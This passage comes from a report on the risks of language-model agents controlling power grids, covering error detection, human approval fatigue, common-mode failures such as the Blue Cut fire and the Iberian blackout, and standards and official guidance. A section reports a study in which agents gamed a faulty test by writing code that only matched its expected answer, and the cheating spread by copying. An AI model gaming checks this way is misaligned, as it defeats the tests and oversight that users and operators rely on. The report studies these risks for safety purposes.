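| Correction of every action, without detection | 0 | 0 | 50.0 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0 | 0 | 32.7 MWh |

In the worst unprotected case, a unit or scale error in the dispatcher's message raised the voltage at seven nodes above the 105% limit, to as much as 106.7%. No meter was faulty and no agent reported a problem. With GridAnchor, the highest voltage in the same step was 104.3%.

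Only three of the 257 errors injected into the forecaster or the estimator led to an unsafe action, although many affected the dispatcher's messages. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the dispatcher's own output. In this system at least, checking the final action matters more than checking every message before it.

Bahi and Masrur also report that the simpler detectors did nearly as well at preventing violations, with differences too small to be significant over 16 days. GridAnchor was not clearly the best at detecting false claims either. It scored 0.846 out of 1, while a method that recomputes each claim several times and looks for disagreement scored 0.874 when given the same tolerances.

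Some errors mostly escaped detection. A physical check has little to detect in an old message whose numbers are still consistent with each other, or in a wrong forecast for a single node. GridAnchor flagged only 27% of the load-forecast errors that the forecaster made without any injection. Recomputing the forecast with five models caught 19%, since models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

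The dispatcher in these tests was a tiny language model with 0.83 million parameters, which Bahi and Masrur trained from scratch to imitate an optimiser. It read and wrote numbers in a strict format. A large model that reads reports in prose could pass on errors differently, perhaps by inventing a reason for an odd value instead of repeating it. So the finding that few upstream errors reach the equipment needs testing on such models before a utility relies on it.

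### What can a human approver catch?

A person could approve each action to catch errors that the model and the automatic checks miss, but people soon stop examining requests that are nearly always harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or change a file. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

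A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89.0% of the same commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised that to only 89.6%, because they caught just six commands that the checker missed.

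Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Control-room operators may well do better, because they have more training and know that a mistake can black out a town. The decline over a session should still concern a utility, because an operator who approved one action in every five-minute dispatch interval would reach the fiftieth in just over four hours, well within a shift. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

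Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests for approval. Part of the difference may be that people reject safe plans when they want something else. Even so, it suggests that a utility would get more useful oversight from an operator by asking for a few decisions about whole plans, such as the evening's battery schedule and its limits, than by asking them to approve hundreds of individual requests.

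An attentive operator also can't catch an error without the information needed to recognize it. The operator at Oldsmar could catch the wrong chemical setting because the number on the screen was absurd. The false data in Xia's tests produced no such number, so an operator would have needed the customers' meter readings to notice the problem. Rules that require human oversight help little in such cases unless the approver also gets independent evidence.

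The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for that evidence. Even without injected errors, the dispatcher in Bahi and Masrur's study sent a false message in 0.38% of steps, or about once every three days. Most of these messages misstated how much curtailment the dispatcher's action would produce. GridAnchor caught all 18 of these curtailment errors by recalculating the amount, which ordinary software can do before an operator sees the request.

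Warnings also need care, because when GridAnchor flagged any claims, on average 85% of them were false alarms. This is partly because one false value makes related values look wrong. GridAnchor was better at identifying the source of an error, and named the right agent in 82% of the steps with an injected error. An operator would probably learn more from a warning that the forecaster's latest message is unreliable than from a list of 20 suspect voltages that are mostly correct.

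## Can many agents fail at the same moment?

An operator who approves one agent's plan can't tell from it whether thousands of other agents are about to do the same thing. Grid operators hold enough power in reserve to replace their largest power station or line if it suddenly fails. A single home battery is far too small to affect that calculation if batteries fail for separate reasons, but in a common-mode failure, one shared cause stops many devices at once.

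Suppose each of the 10,000 home batteries in the aggregator's 50-megawatt fleet has a 1% chance of failing on a given evening. If the failures are independent, around 100 batteries fail, and almost never more than 150. The aggregator loses about half a megawatt, which spare batteries can cover. Now suppose the 1% is instead the chance of a faulty software update that stops every battery. The average loss over many evenings is the same, but on one evening in a hundred the aggregator loses all 50 megawatts, and the spare batteries stop too.

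Grids have already had failures from shared settings, without an attacker or a language model.

### The Blue Cut fire, 2016

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt transmission line. Protection equipment correctly cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, but solar farms across the region suddenly cut their output by 1,178 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's large grids. Its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traces most of the loss to two settings.

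The first setting accounted for about 700 megawatts of the lost power. The fault briefly distorted the voltage wave, and some inverters miscalculated the grid's frequency as below 57 hertz, though it never went below 59.867. At such a low reading, the inverters disconnected after 10 milliseconds, less than one full cycle of the wave, and stayed off for about five minutes. The second setting accounted for about 450 megawatts. It made inverters stop feeding in power whenever the voltage was more than 10% above or below normal.

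The 57-hertz setting came from a table in one of NERC's own standards, which listed "instantaneous trip" at that frequency. A plant was allowed to disconnect there to protect its equipment, but many manufacturers believed it had to. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar sites and ten inverter manufacturers in the event, so a variety of suppliers did not prevent it. Variety may still have limited the loss, because when manufacturers replayed recordings of the fault into their inverters, one particular model produced the false frequency reading.

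The manufacturer and the California ISO agreed that inverters would wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency, which is long enough for a brief distortion to pass. The delay addressed only one of the causes. NERC's simulations showed that a single transmission fault could push the voltage below the 10% threshold at inverters with a combined output of about 7,200 megawatts. One manufacturer indicated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying power at such voltages. More losses followed, including one in California in October 2017, described in NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), and one in Utah in April 2023, described in NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report*.

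The Blue Cut event involved large solar farms, and the local utility found no noticeable loss among small systems in 2016. The event is therefore good evidence about shared settings, but it doesn't show how rooftop panels behave.

### Data centres in Virginia, 2024 and 2026

Electricity consumers can also disconnect from the grid at the same time. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Automatic controls tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, and the original fault and these attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds.

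Many nearby data centres were set to switch to backup power after three such dips within a minute, and to stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. NERC's *Incident Review* puts the total at about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres. The line's repeated reconnection and the data centres' counting of dips were each sensible on their own, but nobody had planned for them acting together. Repeated reconnection restores a line quickly when a fault is temporary, and counting dips protects expensive computers from an unreliable supply.

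In 2024, frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks. A loss of similar size followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, which operates the transmission grid in Virginia and neighbouring states. In the 2026 event, a single fault led data centres to disconnect 2,970 megawatts of demand. The sudden fall in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group, with more than 1,000 megawatts, to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, and its operators took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within the required range.

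The correction is still incomplete. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert from May, lists seven actions for grid companies, such as finding out data centres' protection settings and working with the centres to keep them connected through short dips. The companies must report what they have done but don't have to carry out the actions. PJM expects enforceable rules on staying connected to arrive in 2027.

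### The Iberian blackout, 2025

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel working for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found that the blackout had many interacting causes (ENTSO-E, 2026), so it is only partly comparable to Blue Cut and Virginia.

The comparable part is a rule for Spanish wind and solar plants. Plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, and many of these absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output. If a plant that generates 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power drops to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10 units, so the local voltage rises even if it is already too high.

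From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage rose. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57, followed nineteen seconds later by 727 megawatts near Badajoz and then by another 928 megawatts in several provinces. Each loss removed more of the absorption that had held the voltage down. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 2.5 gigawatts was lost in about 78 seconds. Some plants disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to withstand, and small rooftop systems also disconnected as the voltage rose. According to pv magazine, the panel could not establish why some of the generators disconnected because data were missing.

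The failure in Spain was a cascade, in which each loss made the next more likely, while the Californian inverters all reacted to the same event. The 2026 loss in Virginia had elements of both. Spain also had weaknesses unrelated to shared settings. Some conventional power stations controlled voltage less than they should have, and operators had to switch on voltage-lowering equipment by hand, which took too long. Emergency plans disconnected customers as intended, but they were meant for a shortage of power, not excessive voltage.

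The panel recommends that renewable plants respond to the actual voltage, that grid operators check plants' protection settings, and that small solar systems stay connected through short periods of high voltage. It also wants automatic control of the equipment that operators had switched by hand. An agent might have been faster than those operators, but for a job with one measurement and one switch, a fixed automatic rule is simpler and easier to test.

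### What could a fleet of agents share?

The Iberian report also warns about rapid changes in output, and Enlit cites the report's example of solar plants that quickly cut generation when prices turn negative. Agents could cause the same problem without making any mistake. If 10,000 homes used the home energy agent that El Makroum and colleagues built, with the same price feed and similar deadlines, their cars would all start charging in the same cheap quarter-hour. At 7 kilowatts each, they would add 70 megawatts of demand within seconds. That quarter-hour may have been cheap only because forecasters expected little demand.

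Agents that share a model may also share its mistakes. *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) describes a simulation in which the language model Llama-3.3-70B helped reduce demand among 40 households. The model chose among four planning methods, and ordinary software turned its choice into orders. It chose the same method in all five runs, although a different one gave the best result every time. When software combined the model's advice with its own scores, the choice moved to a third method, again in all five runs. Five runs on one small network are little evidence, and a follow-up with five models found that the uniformity depended on the model. Still, copies of one model in similar situations are likely to make the same choice.

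Before the Blue Cut event, engineers at several companies made the same mistake in reading a table in NERC's standard. An agent that prepares inverter settings would have to interpret similar tables, and a thousand copies of one model would be even more likely than the engineers to interpret them the same way. If the agents had permission to change the settings, one misreading could be in effect at every site long before a fault exposed it.

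Agents may also share a data supplier, and one wrong weather forecast can make every agent that uses it err in the same direction. An update can change the behaviour of a whole fleet overnight, much as one remote block stopped Deye's inverters in several countries. Agents may also rely on the same hosting service. In de Curtò and de Zarzà's follow-up, the models ran on one such service, which occasionally took far longer than usual to respond. A delay like that could make many agents miss the same dispatch deadline.

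### How cheating spread among 256 agents

Agents can also acquire a common fault by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code that merely produced the answer the test expected, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that wrote such code anyway was cheating. (Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.)

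Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Over several rounds, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

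Experiments with single agents and small teams show what caused the copying. The table combines several of these with the network results. All used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but their set-ups differed, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and nearly always rejected | 34% |
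| An accepted cheat, plus a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, plus the same warning | 20% |
| Network: at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
| Network: no cheating neighbour | 2% |

The wording of the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. Agents that had not seen anyone else's work cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and in 4 of 68 without that sentence. Adding a similar line to a fleet's shared prompt could change every agent's behaviour.

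These tasks were very different from grid control. The agents wrote code and could not pass without cheating. Each could also read a neighbour's working cheat line by line, whereas a battery normally receives only numbers from its neighbours. Even within the study, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the trials where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

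The closest equivalent on a grid would be a group of aggregators' agents that share a log of past dispatches and are paid for passing an automatic check of how much power they delivered. If one agent exploited a flaw in the check, the others would see in the log how it did so and that it worked. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. For the aggregators, that could mean confirming deliveries with the utility's own meters before the log marks them as successful. Copying also takes several rounds, so an operator has more time to notice it than a failure caused by a shared setting.

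### Do different models fail separately?

Using several models is an obvious remedy, but a similar approach to software worked less well than engineers had hoped. They expected separate teams writing the same program to make different mistakes, which a majority vote would remove. Experiments found that independently written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, as Xia notes. In the best-known experiment, published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million test cases.

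Programs can fail together even when their programmers never copied from each other, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, and each of two programs fails on half of those and on no others. Each program then fails in 0.5% of all cases. If the failures are independent within the hard cases, both programs fail on a quarter of them, which is one in 400 of all cases. That is a hundred times the rate of one in 40,000 that we would expect if the failures were independent across all cases.

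Results for language models are similar. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, adding a different model as a second checker helped only a little when both models read the same data, and Bahi and Masrur's five forecasting models often missed the same errors. Vaid's results are more encouraging, since a model that doesn't copy cheats could stop them from spreading through a mixed group. But this remains untested because every agent in the large networks ran the same model.

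Using different models also creates more work, because a utility has to test each one separately and its operators have to learn how each one fails. Different models are probably most useful where agents interpret documents or choose plans. They don't help when agents respond to the same price feed, because the better the models are, the more reliably they will all find the same cheapest hour.

### Slower and staggered changes

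NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that sudden losses of large loads happen in seconds and leave little or no time for a real-time response. Staggering can create that time when the change is an order rather than a protective reaction. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent order all 10,000 batteries to stop. If each battery waits a random time of up to ten minutes before stopping, a utility that notices and cancels the order after two minutes loses about 10 megawatts instead of 50.

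Ordinary software in each device should choose the random delay, because copies of the same language model might well pick the same "random" minute. The utility also needs a way to cancel the order without relying on the faulty agent.

A limit on the rate of change works similarly. In Spain, some plants without such limits changed their output so fast that the effect on the grid was comparable to switching equipment on or off, and the panel recommends smoothing these changes. NERC's review of the 2024 Virginia event likewise advises operators to agree in advance how fast large loads may reconnect, because demand that returns all at once can also unbalance the grid.

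A rate limit has to cover the whole fleet as well as each device. If 10,000 batteries may each change their output by only 1 kilowatt a minute, they can still change their combined output by 10 megawatts a minute. When a power station fails, batteries are valuable because they respond within about a second. Rate limits should therefore apply to orders from a coordinator and leave each device free to respond quickly to the frequency it measures itself.

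Neither measure would have prevented the Blue Cut loss, since no coordinator gave an order. The five-second delay helped there because it stopped inverters from acting on a brief false reading.

### Limits in the device, and who sets them

Device limits that no coordinator can override are the strongest protection against a faulty agent. An inverter that rejects any setting that would take the local voltage out of range will do so whether the order comes from a faulty model or an attacker. But local settings contributed to all three events above. The data centres' rule protected their computers but endangered the grid, and inverters in California disconnected because of a limit that their makers thought was compulsory. Identical limits can themselves be a source of common-mode failure, like the identical equipment at the Polish wind and solar farms.

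Someone who can see the whole grid therefore has to check how the limits work together. Under NERC's May alert, planners should list credible events in which many data centres drop out at once, and a change in a data centre's settings should trigger a new study. A utility could apply both ideas to agents. It could count all the devices that depend on one model, prompt, data supplier or update channel as a single power station, and keep their combined capacity below the reserve available to replace it. It could also treat a new model version like new equipment, starting it at a few sites and requiring a new study before it runs the rest.

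Fifty megawatts is a small loss for a large grid. But if 80 aggregators of that size used the same company's agent, that agent would control 4,000 megawatts, slightly more than the demand that left PJM's grid in July 2026. The grid operator could plan for losing all 4,000 megawatts at once only if the aggregators disclosed which agent they use.

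## What do technical standards and official guidance ask for?

Engineering standards have long covered how an inverter should behave during a disturbance, how a utility should divide its control network and how reliable a safety device must be. Most predate proposals to use language model agents on grids, so they cover the equipment around an agent and barely address the agent itself. Since December 2025, government agencies have begun to fill that gap with voluntary guidance. The standards are also voluntary unless a regulator, a utility or a contract makes them compulsory.

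### Standards for the devices

IEEE 1547, published by an engineering society, is the main American standard for connecting DERs to the local grid. Manufacturers build to it, and utilities choose its adjustable settings. Under the 2018 edition, amended in 2020, a device must stay connected for at least 299 seconds if the grid frequency drops as low as 57 hertz or rises as high as 61.8. The rule guards against mass disconnections like the one during the Blue Cut fire.

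The standard also sets defaults for disconnecting and reconnecting. A device disconnects when the voltage stays above 110% of nominal for 2 to 13 seconds, depending on its performance category, and almost at once above 120%. It reconnects only after voltage and frequency have been normal for five minutes. It then raises its output gradually, though a small device may wait an extra random time instead.

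IEEE 1547 requires distributed energy devices to have a communication interface through which someone can limit their output, but it leaves the security of that interface to other documents. One is IEEE 1547.3, which IEEE rewrote in 2023 as a cybersecurity guide for manufacturers, aggregators, installers and utilities. It gives non-binding recommendations on risk assessment, network design, access rights, data protection and recovery from an attack.

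In 2023, the American testing company UL Solutions and the national laboratory NREL published UL 2941, which sets criteria that a laboratory can test for manufacturers of inverters and similar equipment. The criteria cover areas such as user accounts, encryption and software updates. A certificate shows that a device had these protections when the laboratory examined it, but it does not show that an authorised instruction to the device is sensible.

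### Standards for control systems

IEC 62443 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Different parts cover equipment owners, installers and manufacturers. The owner divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and lets them communicate only through defined channels called conduits. The owner then sets a target security level for each zone.

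| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means and few resources |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation |

A sensible design would put the agent in its own zone, with a conduit to the batteries that carries only one kind of order, such as a new export limit. CERT Polska recommended the same kind of restriction after the heat plant attack. Zones make it harder for an intruder to reach the agent or to move from it to other equipment, but they do not stop the agent from sending a bad order of the permitted kind.

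IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Designers identify the hazards, define a safety function for each, such as shutting down a boiler before its pressure becomes dangerous, and assign each function a safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that seldom has to act, the level limits the average probability that it will fail when needed. That probability must be below 10% for SIL 1, 1% for SIL 2, 0.1% for SIL 3 and 0.01% for SIL 4.

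These figures are a rough benchmark for safety gates. The best gate in Xia's study approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under false data, which would be within the limit for SIL 1. Under attacks adapted to the gate, it approved 20%, which is too high for any level. The comparison is loose because IEC 61508 also requires a disciplined development process, and because an attacker can choose when and how to strike, so attacks don't occur at random like faults.

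The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has little on AI. Its part on software lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" for safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. A companion technical report from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety methods can show that they are safe fully, with additional measures, or not at all. It also separates AI inside a safety function from AI that only affects the function indirectly, for instance by changing how often it has to act.

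An agent that proposes export limits to a gate would have that indirect effect. If the gate misses 3.1% of unsafe proposals, an agent that makes ten a year will get one through about every three years, while an agent that makes a thousand will get 31 through every year. To judge the gate, a utility therefore needs to know both its miss rate and how often the agent proposes something unsafe.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI

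The most relevant official document is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December. American and Australian agencies led the work, joined by agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The document is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and explicitly covers language models and agents.

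**Understand AI.** The first principle covers what can go wrong, from false alarms to models that become less accurate as a plant changes. CISA and its partners take their clearest position on language models here, saying they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and a model can make up a plausible answer. The agencies also worry that staff will lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They recommend training people to check AI output against other sources, such as separate temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

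**Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Under the second principle, operators should first ask whether an established tool would do the job. This is worth asking for export limits, since a simple script with Xia's gate released more safe power than any of the Claude models. If the operator chooses AI, its contract should require the supplier to disclose where the product contains AI and where the model runs. The operator should control when AI features are on, and should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. Data should flow out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI permanent inbound access.

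**Establish governance and assurance.** The third principle covers responsibilities, audits and testing. The agencies advise operators to test the AI on separate equipment first, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. Operators should also define thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. The agencies acknowledge that existing international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

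**Embed oversight and fail-safe practices.** The fourth principle starts from the view that "humans are responsible for functional safety". If an AI system only makes recommendations, the operator can put them through its usual process for approving changes. The agencies urge caution about AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI updates control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or other triggers that bring in a person. Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs under a separate identity, so investigators can tell its decisions from a person's.

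When the AI fails, the process should return to conventional automation or manual operation without interrupting critical work. The operator should plan in advance how to bypass or replace the AI. This may be difficult. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to a figure an industry coalition cited in November 2026 (The IT Nerd, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, 2026).

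The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, but they don't ban agents from control. They observe that language models typically work in business systems, often on data exported from the plant. What an agent may do therefore depends largely on what counts as a safety decision. In the guidance, safety means physical safety, including protection from damage to equipment and property. Too high a voltage can damage appliances, so deciding that an export is safe for the local wires is arguably a safety decision. On that reading, an agent may propose a higher export limit, but a person or conventional software has to decide whether it is safe for the wires.

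### Planning for an intruder who is already inside

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA issued in April with four US government departments and agencies, addresses control from a security perspective. Under zero trust, no user or device gets access merely because it is already inside the network, and defenders assume an intruder has got in. The guide is mainly for US government organisations, though any operator can use it. It has no separate rules for AI, but several of its recommendations suit AI agents well.

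Each segment of a control network should be able to keep its critical functions running without outside connections. Messages should carry digital signatures, which CISA and its partners usually consider more important in operational technology than encryption. Encryption can add delay, and an expired certificate is less likely to halt operations if messages remain readable. The guide also describes specification-based detection, in which software flags any behaviour outside a defined valid range. Even without secure communication, software can check for a device that sends messages too often.

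For changes to equipment, the guide recommends a formal review from several angles, including engineering, safety, operations and maintenance, with a full backup before and after. A utility could not run this process for every five-minute dispatch, but it could use it once to approve the range of limits an agent may set and the conditions under which it may set them, and again whenever the model or its tools change.

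A valid signature doesn't make a reading true, as the Stuxnet case showed. The guide treats emergency access as essential for people, with time limits and strict auditing, but an operator has no obvious reason to give an agent the same access.

### Guidance on agents in 2026

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States released guidance specifically about agents (CISA, 2026). The lead author was the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It is written for governments and critical infrastructure as well as ordinary companies, but it covers agents in IT and refers readers to the December guidance for governance in OT.

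ASD and its partners give more detail than the December guidance on how to restrict an agent. The agent should have only the permissions its current task needs, and should not be able to change them or write to its own logs. Software should enforce limits that the agent can't override. A person should approve any action that is high-impact or hard to reverse, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. An organisation should extend the agent's autonomy in stages and be able to return to an earlier version.

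For actions of moderate risk, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, with a person added when the stakes are high. But Zheng and colleagues found that a second model helps little when both models read the same data, which weakens the case for this recommendation. Another recommendation, to check critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources, has much better support, provided that the sources are independent of each other.

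Another recommendation is that an agent should stop and refer the matter to a person in uncertain situations. This is sensible for the agent, but on a grid, the batteries it controls should keep operating under their own settings.

ASD (2026) repeated the advice about low-risk tasks on 11 August after an incident with an agent. It warned that an agent may technically achieve its objective through a shortcut its user never intended. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October NIST, the US standards agency, joined CISA and the NSA in listing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to reporting.

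NIST's own work on agents in infrastructure is at an earlier stage. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from April, announced a profile that would apply NIST's general AI framework to critical infrastructure. The profile would cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. So far this is a plan for guidance, and the note invites contributions.

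NIST is also preparing lists of security controls for single agents and groups of agents. The October update of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still described both as proposed use cases. (The title changed that month because an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The only outline available for discussion was for predictive AI. A preliminary draft of a broader cybersecurity profile is more concrete. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, it would have organisations keep an inventory of their agents and permissions, and define when to switch off an AI's autonomy during an incident. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST's sessions to gather experience with agents were for finance, health care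 and education, not energy.

| Document | Mainly for | Type | Coverage of language model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1547 | Manufacturers, utilities | Standard | None |
| IEEE 1547.3 | Manufacturers, aggregators, utilities | Guide | None |
| UL 2941 | Manufacturers | Certification criteria | None |
| IEC 62443 | Owners, installers, manufacturers | Series of standards | None |
| IEC 61508 | Builders of safety systems | Standard | None; brief entry on AI for fault correction |
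| CISA, December 2025 | Infrastructure owners and operators | Guidance | Yes, in OT |
| CISA, April 2026 | US government bodies, other operators | Guidance | No separate rules |
| ASD, May 2026 | Government, infrastructure, industry | Guidance | Yes, in IT |
| Sheh and Stanley, April 2026 | Infrastructure operators | Plan for guidance | Planned |

### An agent that raises the limits of 500 batteries

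Suppose 500 home batteries share a local feeder. The utility caps each battery's export at 1 kilowatt but lets an aggregator's agent raise the cap when the feeder has spare capacity. One evening the agent raises all the caps to 5 kilowatts, which permits another 2 megawatts of export. Three things could go wrong.

The batteries' voltage reports, which all pass through the manufacturer's cloud, are too low. The agent therefore concludes that there is room to export more, but the higher export raises the real voltage to 106.4% of nominal, above the 105% limit.

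IEEE 1547 would not prevent the high voltage in this case. The standard makes batteries disconnect when voltage is too high, but the threshold is 110% of nominal and the voltage here is lower. The standard also includes a function that reduces output as voltage rises, but the utility has to have it switched on. With the default values, the reduction begins at 106% and here would be only about a tenth of a battery's rated output.

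IEC 62443, IEEE 1547.3 and UL 2941 would make it harder for an intruder to get into the cloud or the batteries. But if someone does control the cloud, or the cloud has a fault, false voltage reports can still arrive with valid credentials. A range check would also accept them, because each voltage is plausible.

Only the two sets of AI guidance suggest a possible remedy, which is to use alternative sensors and multiple sources. A utility could follow this advice by reading customers' electricity meters. It could also follow the advice literally by querying the batteries a second time, which barely helped in Xia's tests. The guidance doesn't specify that the sources must have no shared cloud, clock or record that could make them wrong at the same time.

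After raising the limits, the agent loses contact with 200 of the batteries. They keep operating under their local settings, as IEEE 1547 requires, and still disconnect if voltage or frequency becomes extreme. CISA's advice to make network segments self-sufficient is also meant to keep equipment working when a connection is lost. But the disconnected batteries keep the raised limits, which may become unsafe when demand on the feeder falls.

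An expiry time on each order solves this. IEEE 2030.5, one of the communication protocols that IEEE 1547 allows, lets an order include a start time and a duration, after which the battery returns to a default. It can also randomize both. Somebody still has to choose the duration and decide to use the randomization. ASD recommends expiry times for permissions that one agent passes to another, but not for orders that agents send to physical equipment. None of the documents covers what the aggregator should assume about the output of the 200 batteries until the orders expire.

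If the agent confuses units and sends a wrong command for 50 kilowatts per battery, a simple range check blocks it, and the battery couldn't deliver that much anyway. A plausible mistake is harder to catch. Suppose the wires can handle only 250 batteries at 5 kilowatts each, but the agent raises the limit to 5 kilowatts for all 500. Each command is valid on its own and comes from an authorised sender, so the device and security standards give no reason to refuse it.

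ASD's hard limits could stop it if one of them applied to the total for the feeder. Human approval could too, if the utility classed the action as high-impact. But one battery on its own is a trivial risk, so an operator who classifies orders one at a time might let all 500 through without review. Approval would also add little unless the approver could see the feeder's capacity.

| Failure | Most direct protection in the documents | What can still get through |
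|---|---|---|
| False measurement | Alternative sensors (CISA); multiple sources (ASD) | Plausible errors that the sources share |
| Lost connection | Default behaviour (IEEE 1547); self-sufficient segments (CISA) | A raised limit that never expires |
| Wrong command | Hard limits and approval of high-impact actions (ASD) | Individually valid orders with an unsafe total |

### Failures that none of the documents covers

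None of the documents covers the case where many aggregators use the same model. The AI guidance warns of failures that spread from one agent to another, and CISA tells operators to find out what AI their suppliers use. But each organisation would check only its own systems, and nobody would have to compare the grid's reserve with the total capacity that depends on one model.

The documents also set no acceptable error rate for an agent's decisions or for the gate that checks them. IEC 61508 sets numerical failure targets, but they apply only if someone has classified the gate as a safety function. If the utility treats the export limit as a commercial setting, a system could follow the guidance whether its gate misses 3% or 95% of unsafe requests.

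The documents also set no maximum age for the measurements behind a control decision. ASD warns against checking an agent's permissions only once, since they may have changed by the time it acts. Conditions on the feeder can change too, and an agent with valid permission may act on a voltage reading from ten minutes ago.

Errors in a utility's records can also make otherwise good precautions fail. The zero trust guide recommends an accurate inventory of equipment and careful documentation of changes. An inventory may list all 500 batteries but record 20 of them on the wrong phase. This kind of error sometimes caused even Xia's improved gate to give wrong results.

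A utility could address much of this in its contract with the aggregator, by capping the total export per feeder, making every raised limit expire, and requiring a recent reading from a meter outside the manufacturer's cloud. The shared model is harder to address by contract, because a utility can't see which agents aggregators use on other utilities' grids.

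## What does the law require before a system may control infrastructure on its own?

As of December 2026, the main laws on grid reliability, cybersecurity and AI in the United States, the European Union and Britain don't ban a language model agent from controlling grid equipment without a person's approval. American rules come closest, because they require certified people in the control rooms of the large grids. Several of the rules apply only to companies or sites above a certain size, and many aggregators fall below it. The laws also don't require every aggregator to name its agent's supplier, a requirement that would let regulators find out how much of a grid depends on one agent.

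| Rule | Who it covers | Main duty | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC standards (US) | Grid operators, and power plants from about 20 megawatts | Meet reliability and cybersecurity standards | In force; smaller solar, wind and battery plants joined by 2026 | Over $1.5 million per violation per day |
| Right to Compute Act (Montana) | Users of AI that controls critical infrastructure, any size | Write a risk policy | 2025 | None in the Act |
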